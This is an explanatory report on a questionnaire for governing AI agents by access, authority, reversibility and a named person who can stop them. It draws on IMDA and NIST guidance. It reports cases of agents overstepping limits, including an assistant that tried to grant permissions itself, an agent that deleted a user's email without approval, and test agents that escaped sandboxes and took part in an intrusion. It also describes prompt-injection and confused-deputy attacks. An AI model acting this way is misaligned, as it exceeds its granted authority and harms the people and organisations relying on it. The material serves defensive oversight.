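# A questionnaire for governing AI tools and agents by access, authority, reversibility and a named person who can stop them

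## What the questionnaire asks, and why it asks about actions

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps and uses tools to pursue a goal, with effects outside the conversation. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, sort IT requests and write code, and someone in each organization has to decide beforehand whether an agent is fit to run. A short questionnaire can help with that decision. It covers what the agent can access, what it can change, whether anyone can undo the change, how much the agent may do alone, and who can stop it. Nearly all of the questions are about the agent's actions rather than the quality of the model's answers.

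Using the same model for two jobs shows why the questionnaire asks about actions. Suppose a shop receives a complaint about a broken lamp. In the first job, the model drafts a reply, and an employee corrects it, sends it and decides whether to refund the £40. In the second, the model sends the reply itself and issues the refund through the shop's payment system. If the model misreads the order and promises £400, the employee in the first job will correct the amount before sending the reply, provided she notices the mistake. In the second job, the shop has already paid out the £400 and promised it to the customer in writing.

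The harm from an attack also depends on what the system can do. A customer can add a line to the complaint telling the system to refund every order on the account. This is a prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. If it works, the drafting tool produces a draft with an odd sentence for an employee to find, while the refunding agent refunds the orders at the shop's expense.

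A better model helps in both jobs, but testing the model shows only how often it makes mistakes. How much harm they do depends on what the shop has connected the model to. In *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts*, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky writes that institutions can correct a faulty paragraph in minutes, but need far longer to repair the damage once an automated system has emailed thousands of people or changed public records.

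### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) contains a convenient list of an agent's parts. It is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version, and was updated on 5 June. The framework covers four areas: limiting risk before deployment, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and what end users need to know.

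An agent is built around a model, which interprets inputs and works out what to do. Instructions in ordinary language define the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a database or making a payment. IMDA also lists planning, the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other, the controls that restrain the agent, and the logs that record what it did.

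Credentials belong with these, although IMDA treats them under identity and permissions. They are the passwords, keys and tokens that another system accepts as proof that the caller may act. The software that joins everything together is often called a harness. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* says the harness determines which actions the agent can take.

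When the refunding agent handles a complaint, the harness gives the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and any stored notes. The model produces structured text that names a tool, an order number and an amount. The harness passes this request to the payment system with a credential. The payment system checks the credential, and perhaps a limit on the amount, and moves the money. It receives none of the reasoning behind the request. The result then returns to the model, which produces the next step, in this case the reply to the customer.

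So the shop could replace the model without changing the agent's power over the shop's money. An agent can also gain power while its model stays the same. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, imagines a support agent at a broadband provider that at first only looks into outages and drafts repair tickets. The provider then gives it credentials to reconfigure the network, message contractors and edit customer accounts, which makes it much more dangerous.

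### Capability, access, authority and autonomy

People who ask how powerful an agent is tend to treat capability, access, authority and autonomy as one quantity. Capability is what the model could do if it had the means. Access is the data, systems and communication channels a tool can reach, whether or not anyone intended it to. Authority is what the organisation permits the tool to do on its behalf. Autonomy is how much the tool may do with that authority without a person deciding.

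A developer's anecdote in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* shows how capability, access, authority and autonomy differ. The developer's team was testing an office assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried the interface that grants permissions. It had the capability to find that route and enough access to try it, but it only had the authority to file a request. It acted autonomously, since no person had to decide anything between the tester's remark and the attempt.

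An agent that has behaved well for weeks can also use its access to do things it has no authority to do. The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 case involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent began deleting emails without her approval. The blog tentatively suggests that the rule was lost when the software compressed a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. Whatever the cause, Yue had given the agent authority only to make suggestions, but its access let it delete emails, and the only safeguard was a sentence in its instructions. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is to enforce human approval through the system where possible, because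 an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in the prompt.

It is hard to say how often agents overstep. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their users' authority in 19.2 per cent of test runs. The figure is second-hand and comes from test conditions, so an organisation should not expect the same rate from its own agent. It does suggest that overstepping is an ordinary failure that can occur without an attack.

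AI models can also have more access than people believe they granted. According to *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, three AI companies disclosed in July and August 2026 that models under cybersecurity evaluation had reached external systems. At Anthropic and Meta, misconfigured test environments gave the models unintended internet access. At OpenAI, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in an internal service and reached the production environment of another company, Hugging Face. The OpenAI models gained access through their capability, since a weaker model with the same permissions would have stayed inside. The four ideas are therefore distinct but not independent, and an organisation that installs a more capable model should go through the access question again even if it has changed no settings.

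IMDA uses two concepts, but the questionnaire needs more. Action-space, which IMDA also calls "authority" or "capabilities", is the range of actions an agent can take, and it depends on the agent's tools and its permissions over them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, and it depends on how detailed its instructions are and how far people are involved. A single term for action-space is enough when the permissions in the software match what the organisation has approved. They did not match in Yue's inbox, and using one word for both permissions and approval would have hidden the mismatch.

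The separation of action-space from autonomy is the more valuable part, because either can grow while the other stays put. IMDA illustrates it with a software engineering agent in four versions:

| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Lists directories, needs approval to read specific files, cannot write or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults, cannot write or reach external systems |
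| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web and modifies files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

An organisation that finds the bottom right-hand version too risky can therefore remove some of the agent's tools, or keep them and require a person to approve their use. Removing tools means losing functions, while requiring approval takes up someone's working time.

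In its risk assessment, IMDA separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from those that affect its likelihood. The scope and reversibility of the agent's actions and the agent's access to sensitive data count towards impact, while autonomy and task complexity count towards likelihood. Access to external systems counts towards both, because an agent can leak data to outside services and pick up hostile instructions from them. Autonomy arguably belongs on both lists too. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for oversight to catch every unauthorised action in time, and an error does more damage if it runs for an hour than if the agent has to wait for approval at the first step.

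### The five questions

In plain words, with the price of a wrong answer, the questions are these.

1. **What can it reach?** If the organisation overlooks a mailbox or a shared drive, confidential data can leave by a route that nobody is watching.
2. **What can it change?** If a tool that everyone takes for a reader can also write, one mistake spreads into records on which other people rely.
3. **Can the change be undone?** If the organisation wrongly believes that it can, it lets the agent act unchecked and discovers afterwards that the email has reached its reader or the sale is binding.
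4. **How much may it do alone?** Too generous an answer lets an error repeat at machine speed, and too strict a one buries staff in approvals until they stop reading them.
5. **Who can halt it?** Without a named role that holds stop-authority, the right and the practical means to halt a tool without first obtaining anyone's consent, the agent carries on while people look for someone to ask.

The first three questions break the agent's action space into parts. The fourth is about autonomy, which an organisation can set in steps from read-only use to autonomous execution. All four concern authority, because each answer covers both what the agent can do and what the organisation has agreed it may do. Trouble usually starts where the two differ.

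It makes sense to ask the questions about each kind of action rather than once about the whole agent. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule after an error, with one that sends email to outsiders. Many assistants do both, so a single answer to the third question would be wrong for part of their work. An organisation that chose a level of supervision between the two would supervise scheduling too much and email too little.

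### Where the questions come from

The oldest source is least privilege, the rule that a user or program receives only the permissions its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out for computer systems in 1975, and it is now common advice for agents. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant, which may not need a broad web search tool if it already has the latest software documentation. IMDA also prefers making a forbidden tool impossible to call to telling the agent in a prompt not to use it. Least privilege deals well with the first two questions but cannot settle the others. The refunding agent needs permission to issue refunds, and it could use that permission to refund the wrong customer.

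Companies have long faced the rest of the problem with their own staff. A delegation-of-authority schedule is a table of which posts may sign which commitments, up to what sum, and who must sign for larger ones. A shop manager might approve refunds up to £200 and refer larger ones to the finance director. An agent can have a line in the same table, but the table was made for people, who will usually ask a colleague about an absurd instruction from a stranger and cannot sign five thousand refunds in a morning.

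Tsipursky joined the two traditions in 2026, though he names only least privilege. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, he proposes an "authority budget", defined as "the maximum delegated power an AI agent can exercise before human approval". In his example, an agent that manages a network may read measurements and recommend changes, but it needs a person's explicit approval to alter routing, reset credentials, communicate externally, change billing records or spend money. He adds that permissions should expire and that every deployment should have a fast way to pause or kill the agent. In his later column on stop commands, he restates the budget as what an agent can read, change, send, spend or deploy, and who must approve.

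"Budget" is a slightly misleading word for this, because permissions don't add up to a total as money does. The right to read a customer list and the right to send email together allow a leak that neither allows alone. Tsipursky describes this problem with multiple agents, which can pool credentials, tools and information and end up with more effective authority than any single permission screen shows. Even when a list of permissions is complete, somebody still has to check what they allow in combination.

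Tsipursky's second device, the permission receipt, is the closest to a form. Before deployment, he says, the institution should write down what the agent can read and edit, which people and services it can reach, its spending limit, when its credentials expire, and which actions a named person must approve. He wants this on one page, in terms a manager can follow without a technical diagram. A nonprofit's receipt might allow an agent to summarise public documents and draft the newsletter, but forbid it to publish unsupervised or export the donor list. The receipt does not list reversibility, though he does call for independent human authorisation of permanent record changes. The named person approves actions, which is a different job from halting the agent, and he mentions an emergency shutoff only later, among the things managers should be able to explain. Both devices come from opinion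 columns, and neither column reports a trial in a working organisation.

The question about whether an action can be undone has better support from practice. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored every type of IT ticket before deploying an agent on its internal helpdesk. The scores reflected how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used them to decide how much the agent could do alone, so the agent handled password resets by itself and did not touch production deployments. The Business Times argues more broadly that recoverability should determine how much autonomy an agent gets.

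A search found no column in which Tsipursky presents his points as a questionnaire, and no standard form from anyone else that includes all five questions. The grouping and wording of the questions are a synthesis. The questions about reach, change and approval come from the permission receipt and from IMDA, and the question about reversibility comes from IMDA's risk factors. The requirement for a named role with authority to stop the AI is stricter than Tsipursky's shutdown test, which requires an authorised person to give the order but does not specify who that person should be.

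## Access: what data and systems the tool can reach

An agent's settings page lists the connections someone meant to make, but these often open others that no settings page shows. Whoever answers the first question has to trace everything the agent can reach through these connections and list it in an inventory.

### Making the inventory

The inventory for the shop's refunding agent starts with the systems the agent connects to: the support mailbox, the order database, the payment system and a shared drive that holds the returns policy. The harness has a tool for each, so its configuration names all four. The computer the agent runs on also belongs on the list, because it has its own files and network connection, but it will not appear in the configuration. Ready-made connectors belong on the list too. Many of these follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models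 to tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which MCP servers frequently ran with broad access to their host machines.

The next entries are the agent's permissions on each system, classed as read, write, send, spend or delete. They record what the system will accept from the agent. If the prompt tells the agent to stay out of the payroll folder but the drive would still open it, the entry is "read". Logging in as the agent and trying is the way to find out. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, makes a similar point in Biometric Update about checking whether an employee can open a dashboard. A test with a service account, which belongs to software, proves only that the service account can open it.

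The inventory should also list the agent's stored credentials and the identity it acts under, which determines whose permissions apply and whose name goes in the log. Developers often give an agent an API key, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such a key gives broad access to the service without proving who is presenting it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. The inventory should therefore include any credential in a file the agent can read, whether or not anyone issued it to the agent. Users can also give the agent credentials during a task. The post warns that an agent could ask for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting further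 information from a person.

Finally, somebody follows each credential to see what else it opens. For the shop, the result might look like this:

| System | Permissions | Acts as | Credential | What that opens in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Read, send | Shared support account | Password in the harness's settings file | Accounts elsewhere that send password resets to this address |
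| Order database | Read | The agent's own account | Key valid for a year | Every customer's address and phone number |
| Payment system | Spend | The finance manager | Key in the same settings file | Payments to suppliers |
| Shared drive | Read | The agent's own account | Token that expires hourly | A spreadsheet with the login for the shop's advertising account |

The shop's agent can pay suppliers because a colleague set up refunds with the finance manager's key, and it can buy advertising because another colleague keeps logins in a spreadsheet. Nobody decided that it should be able to do either. The shop should now check what the advertising account gives access to, and repeat the check for anything it finds until nothing new turns up.

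This order of work is a synthesis. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, recommends a simpler register that lists every agent with its owner, its access and the model it runs on. Such a register helps a company notice that it has an agent, but an entry that read "payment system" would not have shown the supplier payments.

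### When two harmless permissions combine

Suppose the agent can read the shop's support mailbox and also use websites to track parcels. The shop registered its courier account under the support address, and the courier's website will email a password reset to that address on request. An agent that can fill in the reset form and read the mailbox can take over the courier account and redirect parcels. Each permission seems harmless on its own and neither refers to the courier account, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time would have had no reason to consider that account.

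Data can leak inside a company in the same way. The database company Snowflake reports that several customers let agents read across the whole account but write only to a single "sandbox" database, where the agents can experiment. Suppose three people can read a company's salary table and sixty can read the sandbox. An agent working for one of the three could copy salaries into the sandbox while preparing a chart, making them readable by all sixty without exceeding its own permissions. A list of the agent's permissions would not reveal this risk, because it does not show which people can read the sandbox.

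Checking every combination of permissions quickly becomes impractical, since ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Listing the places where the agent can read something confidential and the places where it can put something for others to see takes less work. Four sources and three destinations give twelve pairs, and for each pair the reviewer asks whether everyone at the destination is allowed to see what is in the source. This would catch the salaries but miss the courier account. To catch that, the reviewer also has to ask whether any other system treats something the agent can read, such as an emailed link, as proof of identity.

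There is no established technical way to limit what individually permitted actions may add up to. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agents and authorisation and named such limits, or "aggregation bounds", as one of the two main unresolved gaps. For now, an organisation has to do this part of the inventory by thinking through the combinations itself.

### Borrowed accounts and accounts of its own

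An agent that uses the finance manager's key in the shop's inventory is working under a borrowed identity. Fisher and Galluzzo write that people now commonly hand their personal and company credentials to agents. This lets the agent start work at once, but it also lets the agent do everything the lender can do, and its actions are indistinguishable from the lender's in the systems it uses. If a refund goes to the wrong person, the finance manager's name appears in the log. To cut the agent off quickly, the shop has to cancel her key, which also stops anything else that relies on it.

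Borrowing an administrator's account is worse, because the permissions are wider. Vuppala imagines an employee, Emily, who asks the company's assistant for permission to view a dashboard. An assistant that runs under a shared administrator account can grant it directly. The grant looks legitimate because it came from an administrator's account, which is the only account in the log. There is no record of Emily's request or of whether anybody approved it.

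NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A company can then tell from the log whether an employee or her agent took an action, and it can block the agent while she carries on working. A separate identity makes an agent's actions easier to trace, but it does not by itself reduce access. An agent with its own account can still do as much damage as its permissions allow, and those may be an administrator's.

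Companies that give each agent its own account also have to maintain those accounts and close them when they are no longer needed. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. Its risks include identities that outlive their agents, unused credentials that an intruder could exploit, and "identity drift", where an agent becomes more capable while its authorisation stays the same.

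Snowflake sells a compromise in which the agent works through the user's login but gets only those of the user's permissions that are within a limit an administrator sets for agent sessions. New columns in the audit log identify the agent behind each query. The protection depends on Snowflake recognising the session as an agent's, and outside agents have to identify themselves or use a special type of account. An agent that logged in with an employee's ordinary password without identifying itself would presumably escape the limit, so a company that buys this kind of control still has to stop its staff from giving agents their passwords.

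An agent may also borrow the account on an employee's own laptop, where it runs commands under her login. Fisher and Galluzzo expect such arrangements to persist because developers like to work locally. They suggest running the agent in a tightly controlled container, a closed-off part of the machine where it can execute code but reach little else. In the inventory, a laptop agent without a container counts as having access to everything its user can open from that laptop, including any saved logins.

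### The confused deputy and delegated access

Emily's assistant, with its administrator account, is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which somebody steers a trusted program into using its privileges for the wrong party. The steering need not be an attack. Vuppala notes that a deadline or a persuasive user can lead to a permission change just as a hidden instruction can. The dashboard's software receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, so it cannot tell that the assistant is acting for someone who could not have made the change herself.

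Checking for a valid credential is therefore not enough. Surapani and colleagues argue that, before allowing each tool call, the receiving system should check whether the right person authorised that particular action for the current task. This check requires information about whom the agent is acting for and what that person agreed to.

Delegated tokens can record which agent is acting, for which user, and what it is allowed to do. A token is a credential that one system issues for use at another, and OAuth is a widely used family of standards for issuing tokens so people don't have to share passwords. One of these standards, OAuth Token Exchange, lets an agent call a system as itself on behalf of a user and keeps both identities on record. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the request specify one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard.

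Vuppala follows Emily's request through a system designed along these lines. The software takes her identity from her login and looks up the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what she is allowed to discover. It checks that she works on that customer's account, then shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she confirms, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The request system accepts that record only once, and the record expires if unused.

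Emily then asks the agent to give her access because the owner is away, much as the tester prompted Vuppala's own office assistant. The agent tries, but the application refuses because it identifies the agent as the caller, and the agent's connection can only check permissions. A separate service holds the credential needed to change them. The refusal does not depend on the agent's judgment, so the application would also refuse if a malicious document had prompted the attempt.

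The standards leave the organisation to set its own policy on what Emily may delegate. They also help only if the application the agent connects to can distinguish an agent from an administrator. If the shop's payment system issues one all-purpose key per business, it cannot record both identities, and the shop would have to put its own small program between the agent and the payment system to do the checking.

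Access should also end when the task does. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that companies commonly run agents for short periods without realising that the credentials should be equally short-lived. If a key that is valid for a year leaks on its first day, a thief can use it for a year unless somebody notices and cancels it, whereas a token for a ten-minute refund job works for ten minutes at most. Some tokens add protection against theft by requiring the caller to prove that it holds a matching secret. Expiry does little about an agent that goes wrong during the task, since it can issue many refunds in ten minutes. The mandate has to limit those refunds, along with what the agent may pass to sub-agents.

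### NIST's design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026, turns this advice into ten principles. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. It continues the series that began with *Back to the Future*, which belongs to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project's concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 responses.

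According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system that decides what the agent may do should be separate from the one that decides what it will try to do. The agent's actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter.

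Separating permission from planning is the least familiar of these tenets and probably the most useful for the inventory. The tenets call for deterministic access decisions, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, as in an ordinary permission check. If a company instead asked a second AI model to judge whether the first one's request was acceptable, a sufficiently persuasive message could mislead both. NIST combines delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions to stop a confused deputy, so an organisation that has adopted only one of these should not assume it has solved the problem.

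The tenets are a blueprint, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo said NIST normally starts such projects when the standards are much more mature. The NCCoE intends to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Until then, a buyer can use the tenets to question suppliers. A supplier that claims to satisfy all ten should have to explain how it filled the gaps NIST acknowledges.

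### Is read-only access safe?

Organisations that are unsure about an agent often give it read-only access. Snowflake offers a ready-made read-only setting and says that many customers start there, watch what their agents do, and then write a more tailored rule. This is a sensible start because an agent cannot delete a table, issue a refund or change anything else on a system it can only read.

The read-only setting does not keep information confidential. An agent can include anything it reads in its answer, even if the person asking has no right to see it. The security company Delinea, for example, sells a read-only server that lets AI assistants answer questions about who has access to which applications. The server applies each user's permissions. This matters because a list of employees with excessive access would be very useful to an intruder, even one who could not change it.

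Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which text written by other people contains hostile instructions. A model receives its instructions, the user's request and the contents of documents as one sequence of text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is therefore a source of hostile instructions. They regard prompt injection as a way around authorisation and a variant of the confused deputy. For example, a stranger with no account at the company can send an email that makes the agent summarising it follow the stranger's instructions with the user's permissions.

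They conclude that the access check needs to consider where content came from as well as who delegated authority to whom. When a user asks for a refund and the agent calls the refund tool, the agent acts on the user's authority. When the agent calls the same tool because of a line in an attachment, the credential and the delegation look identical, but that line does not authorise the agent to use them. An organisation can apply part of this idea without new technology by listing, for each system the agent reads, who can put text there.

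An outsider can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send information outside. The website Claw Times calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a customer's complaint to a shop includes a line asking for the names and addresses of the last fifty buyers. If the agent can open only that customer's order, it cannot retrieve the list. If it works only from documents written by the shop's staff, it never receives the line. If it cannot send anything, the list appears only on an employee's screen.

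The channel to the outside is the easiest of these to overlook. Opening a web page sends a request to someone else's server, and the address in that request can contain data. So an assistant that can read company mail and browse the web can leak that mail, even if a settings page describes both permissions as "read". Read-only access protects confidential data only if the agent cannot send data outside through any system and everyone who sees its answers is allowed to see everything it can read.

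The natural precaution is to withhold one of the three ingredients. Claw Times recommends dividing the work between read-only and write-capable agents so that no single agent has all three, and blocking outside communication except with approved destinations. The division offers less protection if the agents pass information to each other. In that case the reviewer should count the two agents as one, because the reading agent's summary can carry both the private data and the hostile text to the sending agent.

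Withholding an ingredient also protects only against data theft. An agent that reads hostile email and issues refunds can lose the shop a lot of money without revealing any data. Some agents also need all three ingredients to do their jobs. The refund agent, for example, has to read complaints from strangers, look up orders and write back.

The shop can limit which data such an agent reads and whom it can reply to. The harness, instead of the model, could choose which order to open, using the order number and the email address on file, and could allow replies only to that address. A customer who planted an instruction could then extract only his own order details, which he already has. This works because whether data is private depends on who receives it. He could still talk the agent into a larger refund, so the shop also needs a limit on refund amounts.

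### When reach exceeds the grant

An inventory compiled from permissions is accurate only if those permissions limit what a tool can reach. They failed to do so in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI test agents were supposed to work in isolation, but the independent evaluator METR found that around 700 took part in the attack. The consultancy Thoughtworks notes that some safeguards were disabled or ineffective and that some tasks encouraged the agents to find another route.

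Those conditions were unusual, and a helpdesk agent with its safeguards on is a different case. But the TechRadar piece reports roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. Its author's own tally is over 80, and about half of the incidents affected an outside party. Anthropic's misconfigured test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. An inventory based on those instructions would have wrongly recorded "no internet access".

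A deploying organisation can guard against that sort of error with fairly little effort. A member of staff uses the agent's machine and account to try to reach a few things that should be out of bounds, such as an outside website or a colleague's folder, and records what happens. This test finds wrong settings but not unknown software flaws or forgotten credentials. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still exploit a vulnerability or pick up an orphaned credential, so removing old credentials reduces an agent's possible access even when nobody meant the agent to have them.

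Thoughtworks wants controls kept where the model cannot rewrite them, and the same should apply to evidence of what the agent did. The TechRadar article recommends relying on logs written by the receiving system and treating the agent's own account of its actions as an unverified claim. To find out which orders the agent opened, the shop should check the order database's logs. This is harder when a supplier hosts the agent and keeps the record of its steps, but the shop still has the logs of its own systems.

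### The access questions and the evidence for them

The questions below split "what can it reach?" into parts that somebody can check. The evidence should come from the systems themselves where possible. Each piece of evidence needs a date, since a new connector or a more capable model can make it obsolete.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which systems can the agent connect to, including the machine it runs on? | The harness configuration, the list of installed connectors, and network records of where the agent has connected |
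| What can it read, write, send, spend or delete in each? | Permissions exported from each system, and the result of trying one forbidden action under the agent's own account |
| Whose identity does it use? | A recent entry from the receiving system's log that names both the agent and the person it acted for |
| Which credentials does it hold or could it find, and when do they expire? | A register of issued credentials with expiry dates, and a search for keys and passwords in every file the agent can read |
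| What do those credentials open in turn? | The completed trace, with the name of the person who followed it |
| Which permissions are harmful together? | The list of confidential sources and visible destinations, with a decision on each pair, and a list of accounts that send password resets to a mailbox the agent reads |
| Can outsiders put text in front of an agent that has private data and an outward channel? | A list of who can write to each source, a list of permitted destinations, and a test with a harmless planted instruction (a pass shows only that this instruction failed) |
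| Does the boundary hold? | A record of attempts to reach prohibited places from the agent's machine and account, checked against the logs of the systems on the other side |

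## Reversibility: what the tool can change and whether it can be undone

The access inventory sorts an agent's permissions into read, write, send, spend and delete. Lenny Zeltser set out these five classes in a 2026 cheat sheet for security leaders who delegate work to AI agents. The classes also help answer the next two questions: what the agent can change and whether anyone can undo it. A mistake in each class calls for a different repair.

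### The five action classes

| Class | Everyday example | Usual way to undo a mistake | What the repair may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up an order | None needed, because the order has not changed | Someone who saw private details |
| Write | Correcting a delivery address | Put the old address back | A parcel on its way to the wrong house |
| Send | Emailing a customer | Send a correction | A customer who acted on the first email |
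| Spend | Refunding £40 | Ask for the money back | Fees, or a recipient who refuses |
| Delete | Removing a customer's account | Restore it from a backup | A gap where newer data used to be |

Zeltser defines a write as a change the AI can undo on its own, and a delete as the removal of something that people can recover only from a backup, if at all. The class therefore depends on what the system keeps, not on what the action is called. If the order database keeps no history, an agent that overwrites an address has deleted the old one. If a storage service keeps "deleted" files in a bin for thirty days and the agent can restore them, deleting a file there counts as a write. Spending includes API credits and usage quotas, so an agent that repeats a failing request all night can run up a bill without access to a bank account.

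One request can belong to two classes. A refund, for example, often triggers an automatic email, which makes it both a spend and a send. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) handles this by grading each tool call according to its worst effect. The five grades are no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An effect is compensable if a further action can produce an acceptable substitute for the old state at a limited, knowable cost.

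The two schemes classify disabling a user's account differently. Zeltser gives it as an example of a write, because the AI can enable the account again. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access among the actions that are hard to recover. Both views are reasonable, since re-enabling the account takes a moment but the user may have missed a deadline while locked out.

People using the same written scheme still grade tools differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions, the ratings matched the project's draft for 75 tools and were higher for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. An organisation that grades its own tools should record these assumptions beside each grade so that the next reviewer can apply the same ones.

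### What restoring a record leaves undone

Suppose an agent wrongly marks a lamp as discontinued in a shop's stock list. The buyer sees the entry, cancels the next delivery and signs a contract with another supplier. An employee can correct the stock list in a minute, but the shop is still bound by the new contract. Disclosure is even harder to undo. If the agent emails a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, deleting the email doesn't help once someone there has read it.

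Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The organisation must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever made the change must already be able to restore that state without help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of the old values can meet the first condition and still fail the other two. Waghmare and Sufi class a message intentionally delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. In the stock example, the shop should treat its own buyer as an outside party too, because the buyer acted on the false entry as a customer might have.

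Someone has to find the consequences before they can repair them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates correcting a stored fact from compensating for a half-finished task and from undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. It calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects rarer still. One cause is missing records. If somebody tampers with the returns policy that the refunding agent reads, the shop can correct the policy at once, but it can find the refunds that relied on the false version only if the log shows which version the agent used for each refund.

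### Can anyone repair it in time?

A working test for reversibility compares times, all counted from the moment the agent acts:

**detection time + repair time < time until the harm becomes lasting**

An action that fails this test is irreversible in practice, even if the software has an undo button. The repair must also be affordable. The formula is a synthesis rather than a published rule, but it puts into numbers Waghmare and Sufi's conclusion that an undo command alone does not justify autonomy.

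If an agent enters a wrong delivery address in a customer record at 10:00 and the courier collects parcels at 16:00, the shop has six hours to correct it. The change is reversible if an employee checks the day's address changes at 15:00 and needs five minutes to correct one. Without that daily check, the shop might only find out from a complaint a week later. The change is then irreversible, even though the database still has the old address and the correction still takes five minutes.

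Whether the effects of a sent email can be undone depends on its content. If the agent gives the wrong Saturday opening hours on Monday, a correction on Wednesday will probably arrive before the customer sets out. If it includes another customer's home address, the email may do lasting harm as soon as the recipient opens it, perhaps within a minute. An agent that writes free text could make either mistake, so the shop has to assume the worse one unless it restricts what the agent can put in an email.

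An instant bank transfer usually arrives within seconds. After that, the shop depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank to return the money. Comparing payments with orders the next morning reveals a wrong transfer too late to stop it. If the shop instead holds every transfer until 17:00 and compares the queue with the orders at 16:00, an employee can cancel a wrong transfer at no cost.

The estimates should assume the slowest likely detection and the earliest likely harm. An average taken from office hours is misleading for an agent that also works at weekends. Detection time is the hardest to estimate because people can't time errors they haven't noticed. A shop can get a rough figure by planting a harmless error, such as a wrong address on a dummy account, and timing how long staff take to report it.

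### Designing actions so that people can undo them

Zeltser advises organisations to make an action recoverable before they let an AI perform it more independently. Doing so either delays the harm or makes it quicker to repair. For example, an agent could disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them.

Soft deletion hides data for a fixed period before erasing it, which leaves time to restore it. The hosting company Railway now waits 48 hours after a deletion, while the coding platform Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour window that opens at five on a Friday afternoon closes at five on Sunday, before the office reopens. At Replit, the user also has to ask the support team to restore the database, so the repair time includes the wait for a reply. Soft deletion also offers little protection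 against an agent that has permission to permanently erase the hidden data.

Staging keeps a change away from live systems until somebody releases it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes how Railway collects proposed changes so that a user can compare them with the current setup and discard any of them before they take effect. Emails and payments can be held in the same way, but they need a check during the delay, because otherwise the same mistakes happen later. If an email is held for only ten minutes, the check probably has to be automatic, such as comparing the recipient's address with the one on the order.

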